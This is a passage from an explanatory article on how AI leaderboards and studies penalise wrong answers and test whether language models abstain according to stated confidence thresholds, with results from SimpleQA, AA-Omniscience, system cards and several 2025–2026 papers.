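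Xing also expects that handling uncertainty will take more computation, because a model has to consider several possible answers and estimate its confidence in each. This could be worthwhile in medicine or finance, where errors cost more than computing, but not in a free chatbot. The mitigation in the experiment does take more computation, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. But GPT-5-mini abstained selectively without any such procedure. In their summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori.

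### Can incentives tell a model what it doesn't know?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the idea that hallucination is a problem of incentives and attribute it to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They argue that a transformer continues text according to statistical patterns and has no internal means of detecting when it lacks the facts. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true. Better benchmarks might make it output "I don't know" more often, but it would have no basis for choosing when to do so.

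As an alternative, they propose a Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the system abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. Such a program may also block true answers that its store doesn't cover.

Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining leads to errors but disagree that hallucination is inevitable. In the preprint, they describe a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than a language model. The example shows that abstention can prevent false answers, but it doesn't refute the argument of Ackermann and Emanuilov, whose own solution also relies on an external store of facts.

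The results for GPT-5-mini are better evidence against their view. The model's guesses on the questions it declined were right far less often than its other answers, which suggests it had some basis for deciding when to abstain. The preprint also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before reinforcement learning, when its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The threshold rule needs only a number that tracks the chance of being right, whether or not the model understands the world in some deeper sense.

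Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a scoring rule gives a model no new information about which of its answers are true. It can only encourage the model to use whatever signs of uncertainty it has. GPT-5-mini had enough of these signs to avoid most of the errors o4-mini made, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

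## AI leaderboards that subtract wrong answers

Some AI leaderboards subtracted points for wrong answers before Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature*. The idea was already in SimpleQA, the question set they used in their experiment.

### SimpleQA's three grades

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to test whether language models "know what they know" (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer is graded incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.

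To rank models, Wei and colleagues took the share of all questions that a model got right and the share of its attempted questions that it got right, and combined them in a kind of average called the F-score. It simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions).

The F-score can reward guessing, even though each attempt increases its denominator. Kalai pointed out to Wei and colleagues that a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the threshold is lower than that. One more attempt with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score if p is above half the current F-score. OpenAI's o1-preview had an F-score of 44.8%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 22% chance of being right. For GPT-4o-mini, with 8.6%, the threshold was about 4%. As with the critical success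 index in weather forecasting, the threshold depends on the test-taker's own record, and it is lowest for the weakest models.

Wei and colleagues suggested closing this loophole with a fixed penalty for wrong answers, such as 9 points. But they considered any particular penalty somewhat arbitrary and reported F-scores in their own results. Google researchers also kept the F-score for *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions.

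### The AA-Omniscience index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a leaderboard that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The questions are meant to test facts that only an expert would know. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered them. Models answer from memory, without searching the web.

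The grader has a fourth category for answers that are nearly complete. If the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The index is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Partially correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, equal to the reward for a correct one, as on a *Jeopardy!* clue. The index runs from −100 to 100.

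The instructions fall between an open and a closed rubric. They tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but they don't state the penalty, so a model can't calculate how confident it should be before answering.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

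Scores have risen considerably since then. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The company also included these scores in version 4.2 of its overall Intelligence Index, so the penalty affected a prominent ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It also renamed the index the net score. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, and the remaining 9% are abstentions or partially correct answers.

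### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right, which also include abstentions and partial answers. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions right and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or 37% of the total, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 6%. Its index was 57 − 37 = 20. Excluding partial answers, about 39% of its answers were wrong.

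The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It is a reasonable measure of bluffing, but it can rise as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If a new version answers those 30 questions correctly and makes the same 20 mistakes, the rate rises to 100%, although the model makes no new errors and its index rises from 30 to 60.

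A model can also get a low rate by rarely answering. Before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the revised benchmark, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and another very small model is third, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on net score, has a rate of about 57%, because it doesn't get 21 of every 100 questions right and gives wrong answers to 12 of those 21.

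### Net scores in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model. Anthropic made the net score a primary metric for honesty in its early 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, because the score rewards models that abstain instead of guessing. Anthropic used the score on AA-Omniscience, on SimpleQA Verified in place of the F-score, and on 100Q-Hard, its own set of difficult questions.

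Opus 4.6 had the highest net scores of the Claude models in the comparison when it used extended thinking, which lets it reason before answering. When Anthropic tried a setting that encouraged the model to spend more effort on each question, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score fell. If the extra answers replaced abstentions, fewer than half of them were right.

Later cards kept the measure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1% of the 100Q-Hard questions right and was unsure about 12.9%. That leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. Opus 4.6 had got 41% right.

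Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a similar trade-off. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The two models are therefore about equally good for someone with a threshold of 50%. Mythos 5.1 would be better for someone with a much lower threshold, and Mythos 5 for someone with a much higher one.

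### How the penalty changes the ranking

The results Jackson and colleagues published in 2025 show how much the ranking depends on the penalty. The table gives points per hundred questions. The share of wrong answers comes from the reported accuracy and hallucination rate, except for Claude 4.1 Opus, whose share comes from the index.

| Model | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1/2 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
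| GPT-5 (high) | 49% | 39 | 14.5 | −10 | −108 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39 | 19.5 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 31% | 36 | 20.5 | 5 | −57 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 22% | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| No answers | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four models, GPT-5 ties for first when wrong answers carry no penalty and comes last when the penalty is 1. When the penalty is 3, Haiku scores highest, although it gets far fewer answers right, but leaving every question blank would score higher than any of the models.

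Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point. All four models would then score higher than an empty answer sheet. But the smaller penalty would lower the threshold for answering to 33% and reward models for giving answers that are more likely wrong than right.

The right penalty depends on how the answers will be used. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an accuracy of 55%, and its index of 33 means it got about 22% wrong. GPT-5.5 was right on 2 more questions per hundred and wrong on 15 more, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below 2/15, a threshold of about 12%. A penalty that low could suit someone trying to recall a film title, who can check each suggestion in seconds. In a system that can look things up, abstaining may only mean running a search, and Jackson and colleagues think cautious models such as Haiku may be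 particularly suitable there.

Today's best models can stay above zero with larger penalties. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% right and 12% wrong, would score 43 with a penalty of 3, but −29 with the penalty of 9 that Wei and colleagues used as an example. A more cautious model could overtake it at a much smaller penalty than 9. Suppose a rival got 60% of the questions right and had Gemini 4's hallucination rate of 4%, which would mean 1.6% wrong. It would trail Fable 5.2 by 58 to 67 with a penalty of 1, but lead by 55 to 43 with a penalty of 3.

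Ravikumar therefore proposes that leaderboards publish scores for a range of penalties. His rescoring of SimpleQA with Chow's threshold shows why a single penalty can mislead. With a penalty of 1, o1-preview has the highest score of the eight models. With a penalty of 2, it falls to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which got only 5.7% of the questions right, comes first. A range of penalties would also show the threshold above which each model stops being worth consulting. However, rescoring can't show how models would answer if they knew the penalty in advance.

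He also wants leaderboards to report how often models abstain on different kinds of question. A model might appropriately abstain more often on medical questions in Swahili because it knows less about them, or it might abstain more often than it does on equally difficult questions in English. An overall score doesn't distinguish these cases, so he recommends comparing accuracy on answered questions of similar difficulty from each group.

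The strongest objection Ravikumar considers is that AI companies have already improved abstention through training, without changing the main benchmarks. He accepts that such training has narrowed the gap but doubts that training can close it. He cites a study in which training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, although the study compared only two pairs of models. If training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a benchmark of questions that can't be answered with the information and tools provided, he would withdraw his claim that new scoring is necessary.

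### Scoring the whole distribution of beliefs

A net score counts only the answer that a model gives, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that uses all of them, with "I don't know" as an extra option. In its default form, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

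(probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0. An optional weight L on wrong answers gives the usual confidence threshold for answering, L/(1 + L).

Burns compares two models that both assign 40% probability to the right answer. One assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", and scores 0.12. A marker who looked only at each model's most likely answer would give both full marks.

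Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks to the new score and tested six language models on them. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model reached only 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, where its accuracy was 67.8%.

These results are less alarming than they look, because the two scales differ. A model that answered everything with 67.8% accuracy would have a net score of only 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. The DCS also lowers the score of a model that reports its uncertainty. If a model estimates a 70% chance that one option is correct and a 30% chance that another is, reporting those probabilities gives an expected score of 0.16, while putting all the probability on the likelier option gives 0.40. The DCS is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Burns intended it to encourage trustworthy behaviour rather than to elicit calibrated probabilities.

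The ordinary net score can also separate the two models in the example if each picks its answer at random according to its probabilities. Their average scores would then be −0.19 and 0.19. The extra factor in the DCS mainly shrinks the more cautious model's score.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these scores depend on the answer key being right. To check SimpleQA's key, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions. After setting aside mistakes by the grader and by that person, they found real problems with 28 questions and estimated an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether the distance between two cities was by road or by air. A model that abstains because of the ambiguity gets 0, while one that happens to match the key's interpretation gets 1. Ravikumar points out that changing the penalty can't fix this.

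Large penalties make errors in the answer key more damaging. Suppose a model knows every answer, but the key is wrong on 3% of the questions. The model scores 97 − 3 = 94 points per hundred questions with a penalty of 1, 70 with a penalty of 9 and −200 with a penalty of 99. A benchmark with this key can't test for 99% confidence, because a model that knew every answer would score lower than one that abstained on every question.

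Other answer keys are worse. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, that found errors in 6.49% of questions overall and 57% of those on virology, though the virology sample was small. If all the virology errors caused the marker to reject the true answer, someone who answered every question correctly would score −14 points per 100 virology questions under a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer.

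Benchmark designers who look for hard questions can collect faulty ones by accident, because a question with a wrong answer key looks hard. While reducing SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all got wrong. They then had to drop 145 of the remaining 1,218 (about 12%), mostly because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Removing easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did in October, carries the same risk, because models that know the true answer will still be marked wrong on the faulty questions that remain.

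The grader can also misjudge whether a model answered. Haas and colleagues graded the same responses ten times and found that the grader often graded the same soft refusal differently. One question was about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The answer key lists 7, but one model replied that the series never states the exact number. Under plain accuracy, this reply scores 0 whether the grader treats it as an abstention or an error. If errors carry a penalty of 1 or 9 points, the grader's choice changes the score by that amount.

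## Whether language models follow a stated penalty

Stating the scoring rule in a question helps only if the model uses it. According to Moon, the model must be willing to abstain, it must compare its estimated chance of being right with the threshold, and that estimate must be informative enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A high abstention rate shows only that a model is willing to abstain. Suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100% over a hundred questions. If it follows the rule, it will abstain on about 50 questions at a threshold of 50% and on about 90 at a threshold of 90%. Another model might say "I don't know" to 90 of the questions whatever the threshold. At the 90% threshold, both would have about the same abstention rate. Testing several thresholds would tell them apart, but a model could still abstain on the right number of questions without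 choosing the ones it is least confident about.

### Permission to abstain

Moon tested small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon tested each one at three stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, making 12 versions in total. Half of the 1,000 short questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and half from PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects.

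The instructions came from Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by leaving every question blank, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question on the penalty scale.

Moon also added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to 500 of the questions. The table shows how often the finished models abstained and the average for all 12 versions.

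| Model | Without the line: t = 50% | 75% | 90% | With the line: t = 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 | 5% | 6% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 | 12% | 10% | 8% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| All 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds. Even when the question stated no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

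Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, but it didn't rise without the line either. Moon also tested four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

The line both mentions abstaining and asks for a short reply, and the mention of abstaining seems to matter more. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Rewording the 75% rule also made a large difference. The models abstained on 35% of questions when the instructions listed the points for each outcome on the abstention-reward scale, but on 10% when the instructions said to answer only if more than 75% sure.

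### Stating the rule in points

Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on all 14,267 PopQA questions. The instructions set a score of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and required the model to state its confidence. Some versions also offered a reward r for saying "I don't know", which sets the confidence threshold for answering at (r + 1)/2.

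| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Coverage, GPT-5 mini | Coverage, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| not mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage by 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8, which should have made the model much more selective, lowered coverage by only another 4. (The paper's appendix gives GPT-5.5 as the identifier of the model it calls GPT-5 mini.)

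Even extreme payoffs changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour less than they should have. To find out whether the model would have been right when it abstained, Zong and colleagues asked for its best guess after every abstention. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining and a penalty of 1, it abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. With a penalty of 100, it should have answered only when it was more than 99% confident, but it abstained on almost the same share, 47%. A reward of 40 for abstaining raised the share to 78%. Abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

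The full I-CALM method adds five principles to the prompt, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence". With these, GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right. Its confidence was therefore informative about whether it would be right, and the principles made it act on that confidence more. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, the principles raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.34 points per question, but abstaining on every question would have scored 0.40. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right, which is below the 70% threshold that the payoffs set.

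Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty instead in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a test they call RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, penalties of up to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The prompt stated the points for each outcome but not the threshold, so a model had to work out that with a penalty of 100 it should answer only if it was at least 99% confident.

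The models went on answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions to answer or abstain that agreed with a model's stated confidence ranged from only 12% to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

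Even that measure can make an overconfident model look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 62%, but its average stated confidence was 85% and it got most of the questions wrong. When a model's stated confidence in a wrong answer is 99%, giving that answer counts as agreement at almost any penalty.

### Declining at 75% and answering at 90%

If a model's confidence in an answer is fixed, and it declines the question at a threshold of 75%, it should also decline at 90%. Moon checked this question by question, using thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99% without the "I abstain" line. On average, the models broke this requirement on 13.5% of questions. The figure was 1.4% for the most consistent version and 40.1% for the finished OLMo 3.

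A model with fixed confidence could not produce these reversals if it followed the rule. But they don't prove that a model ignored the threshold every time, because the stated number could have changed the model's confidence, and some decisions may be close enough for small changes in the prompt to reverse them.

With the extra line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, mainly because the models declined almost everything. This is consistent with a model that follows the rule but has very low confidence in its answers. If OLMo 3 assigned nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on them at every threshold Moon tried. At a threshold of 50%, it abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, and it got 32% of those right when told never to abstain.

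But OLMo 3's stated confidence doesn't fit that explanation. When Moon prompted the model to estimate how likely its answers were to be right, the estimate was at least 90% for 93% of them. Either its stated confidence poorly reflects whatever determines its decisions, or it isn't applying the threshold.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

To isolate the comparison between probability and threshold, Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be correct. Each prompt showed a question, the model's earlier answer, a sentence such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%", and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. At a probability of 80%, it should give the answer under thresholds of 50% and 75% and abstain under a threshold of 90%.

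Moon summarised the responses in a score that is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the finished OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than abstain when its stated probability reached about 55%, 64% and 68%. Its cutoff therefore rose with the threshold, but by too little. Tulu 3's cutoff fell slightly as the threshold rose.

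This is an imperfect test of whether models can compare two numbers, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the probability in the prompt. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only an unspecified quiz question, the average score rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Some models can evidently make the comparison to some degree in the abstract, but do it less well when they see an actual answer.

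Two larger models, both with 14 billion parameters, did better with the question shown. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points, even with the "I abstain" line.

### Multiple-choice questions with no right option

A model also needs to lose confidence when it has no good answer. Kim and Jung (2026) tested this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* by deleting the right option from ten-option mathematics questions. The prompt set the score at 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It also included an instruction to abstain if no option was correct. With no correct option left, abstaining was always best.

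The researchers first checked that the remaining options were wrong. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. Deleting the official answer, 1:4, left 15:60, which is the same ratio. They removed 119 of 1,237 questions because of problems like this or errors in the answer key.

The table shows results for five of the nine models. The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly in all three runs when the right option was present.

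| Model | Accuracy with the right option present | Chose a wrong option after its removal | Same, on questions it had always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 could solve nearly all of these problems, but when the right option was missing, it chose a wrong one about one time in five. Few of these errors came from not knowing the mathematics, since the rate was almost as high on the problems it had solved every time.

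Kim and Jung also tried penalties of half a point and 2 points with six of the models. On questions the models had always got right, the share of wrong choices changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. This is limited evidence that the models are insensitive to penalties, because a model that gives every option almost no chance of being right should abstain at all three penalties, and one that mistakenly gives an option a 90% chance should choose it at all three.

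The instructions had a larger effect. When they described the scoring but didn't mention that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had always got right. The figure was 9% when the instructions mentioned that possibility. Mentioning it gives the model a reason to check whether a question has a right option, though it doesn't identify which questions lack one.

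### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model has informative confidence but doesn't act on it, a separate program can decide whether to answer. The program asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and shows the answer only if the confidence is above the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated how their ten models would have scored with such a program. The table shows the scores of five of them on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + L, so abstaining still scores 0.

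| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the program's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.84 | −0.19 |

The program greatly reduced the losses, but all ten models still scored below zero. Much of the improvement came from abstaining. GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 51%, and the threshold was at least 91%, so the program would have withheld nearly all of the model's answers. That explains why the model's score is so close to zero, and the score doesn't show that the remaining answers were well chosen.

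A threshold can also lower an underconfident model's score. On the easy problems in GSM8K, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 81%, although nearly all its answers were right. When the program withheld some of these answers, the model's average score over all penalties fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425.

Moon corrected the model's confidence before applying the threshold. The model judged whether each answer was true or false, and Moon recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon then used questions with known answers to convert this probability into an actual chance of being right. The next table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 small models. Points are per hundred questions, relative to always abstaining, on the abstention-reward scale.

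| Threshold | Coverage with the line | Points | Coverage with the outside threshold | Points | Points for answering only when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | +2.5 | 46% | +9.2 | +23.7 |
| 75% | 9% | +0.8 | 17% | +1.2 | +11.9 |
| 90% | 8% | −0.5 | 4% | +0.1 | +4.7 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 50%, but at 75% the difference was within the margin of error. At 90%, both methods scored about the same on this scale as leaving every question blank.

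The gain at 50% came mainly from answering more questions. With the line, the models answered very few questions, but more than 80% of those answers were right, compared with the 47% they would have got right by answering everything. Accuracy was not clearly better when Moon picked the same number of questions using the models' true-or-false judgements. The models therefore had some useful information about which answers were reliable, but the stated threshold didn't determine how many questions they answered.

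The correction also depends on the questions used to make it. When Moon made it with TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but only about 52% of those answers were right. It scored 6.6 points per hundred questions below always abstaining, while the simple "I abstain" line scored 0.5 above. When Moon made the correction with PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious and answered only 11% of questions at the same threshold. The program still ranked the answers in the same order, but its cutoff for answering was wrong.

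Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, met the same difficulty with a more elaborate method. They kept the answers of the model Qwen3-14B fixed and trained a separate copy on 8,000 examples from TriviaQA to predict which answers were right. They compared the trained copy with a corrected true-or-false judgement like Moon's, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. On new TriviaQA questions, the trained copy raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it still did better than the simpler method but scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

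A company that uses an outside threshold therefore needs labelled questions like those its users ask, and has to recheck the correction when its users' questions change.

### Training a model on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to teach the finished OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared with no rule, with an instruction never to abstain, and with thresholds of 50% and 90%. Under the two thresholds, the example response answered only if the model's corrected chance of being right was high enough, and otherwise said "I don't know".

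The first fine-tuned model responded erratically to thresholds it hadn't seen in training. Moon then trained another version with thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table gives the coverage of both versions and of the original model with an outside threshold applied.

| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | Outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% | 68% |
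| 50% | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 60% | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should make it more willing to answer. This may be because the examples gave it little to generalise from. At 90%, the example response was an answer for only 3.3% of the training questions, so the model was in effect trained to abstain on almost every question at that threshold.

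Training on four thresholds reduced reversals from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%. The model also scored above zero at 40% and 60%, neither of which it had seen in training, but at 75% it did no better than always abstaining. It also failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at an unfamiliar threshold such as 60% to match the outside rule for 60% more closely than the rules for 50% and 70%. This second version came from a single training run with 50% more examples than the first, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

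Neither version stayed cautious when the wording changed. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at a threshold of 75% to about 93% for both. When the instructions stated penalties of 1, 3 or 4 points instead of a percentage, the first version answered between 32% and 42% of questions, and this share did not fall as the penalty grew. It had apparently learned to respond to particular sentences instead of the scoring rule they describe.

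Moon had more success with Qwen2.5-7B. After training on the same two thresholds, the model scored 0.088 points per question at a threshold of 75%, which it had not been trained on, up from −0.054 before training. The result comes from one training run and 500 questions, but it means other models need not fail as OLMo 3 did. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model directly for its score under a penalty.

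### Why frontier models seemed to respond

In the *Nature* experiment, four frontier models generally abstained more as the printed threshold rose, which seems to conflict with Moon's results. However, the instructions for a threshold of zero forbade abstaining, so moving from zero to 50% changed both the threshold and whether the models were allowed to abstain. Only the changes between 50%, 75% and 90% isolate the effect of the threshold.

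Moon compared the small models using the same instructions and 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% changed the abstention rate from 88% to 86% for OLMo 3, from 24% to 22% for Tulu 3, from 11% to 12% for OLMo 2 and from 18% to 20% for SmolLM3. None of these is a clear increase. The conflict therefore probably comes from a difference between the models, not from the instructions or the type of question.

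Model size may explain part of that difference. When Moon supplied the probability of being right, the larger model responded more to the threshold in all three families that allowed a comparison. OLMo 2, for example, scored 0.01 with 7 billion parameters and 0.25 with 32 billion. But size had little effect on how the models handled their own answers. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points in eight additional models with up to 32 billion parameters.

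A model can also score well even if it doesn't follow the threshold. Without the line, the larger OLMo 2 scored 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 75%, because about 88% of the answers it gave were right. But it abstained on 40% of questions when the threshold was 50% and on 37% when it was 90%.

Other studies suggest that frontier models, which are much larger, respond to the stated number but by the wrong amount. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Moon also describes *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a 2025 study in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew. The models made better choices when the researchers split answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score into separate steps.

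Wording could explain why Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini responded so little to the penalty in Wang and colleagues' tests. The prompt stated only the points, while the *Nature* instructions stated the threshold as a percentage. A capable model may be able to apply a stated threshold but fail to derive one from a penalty. Wang and colleagues also used smaller versions of the commercial models, so model size could explain the result instead. Giving Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 the same questions with both wordings would separate the two explanations.

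The measured abstention rate can also depend on how researchers count abstentions. Moon used a language model as the grader and compared it with a simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. Without the "I abstain" line, more than a third of the abstentions that the grader counted had no such phrase, and for Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3, almost none had one. With the line, the two methods disagreed on only 0.4% of replies, so the counting method can't account for Moon's main result, the high and nearly constant abstention rate.

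Other findings do depend on whether the grader or the program classifies the replies. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. The share of OLMo 3's questions with reversed decisions rose from between 30% and 40% with the grader to between 32% and 54% with the program, while for the other three families it fell to at most 2.3%. The grader is probably more accurate, since it agreed with Moon's checks on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for the program.

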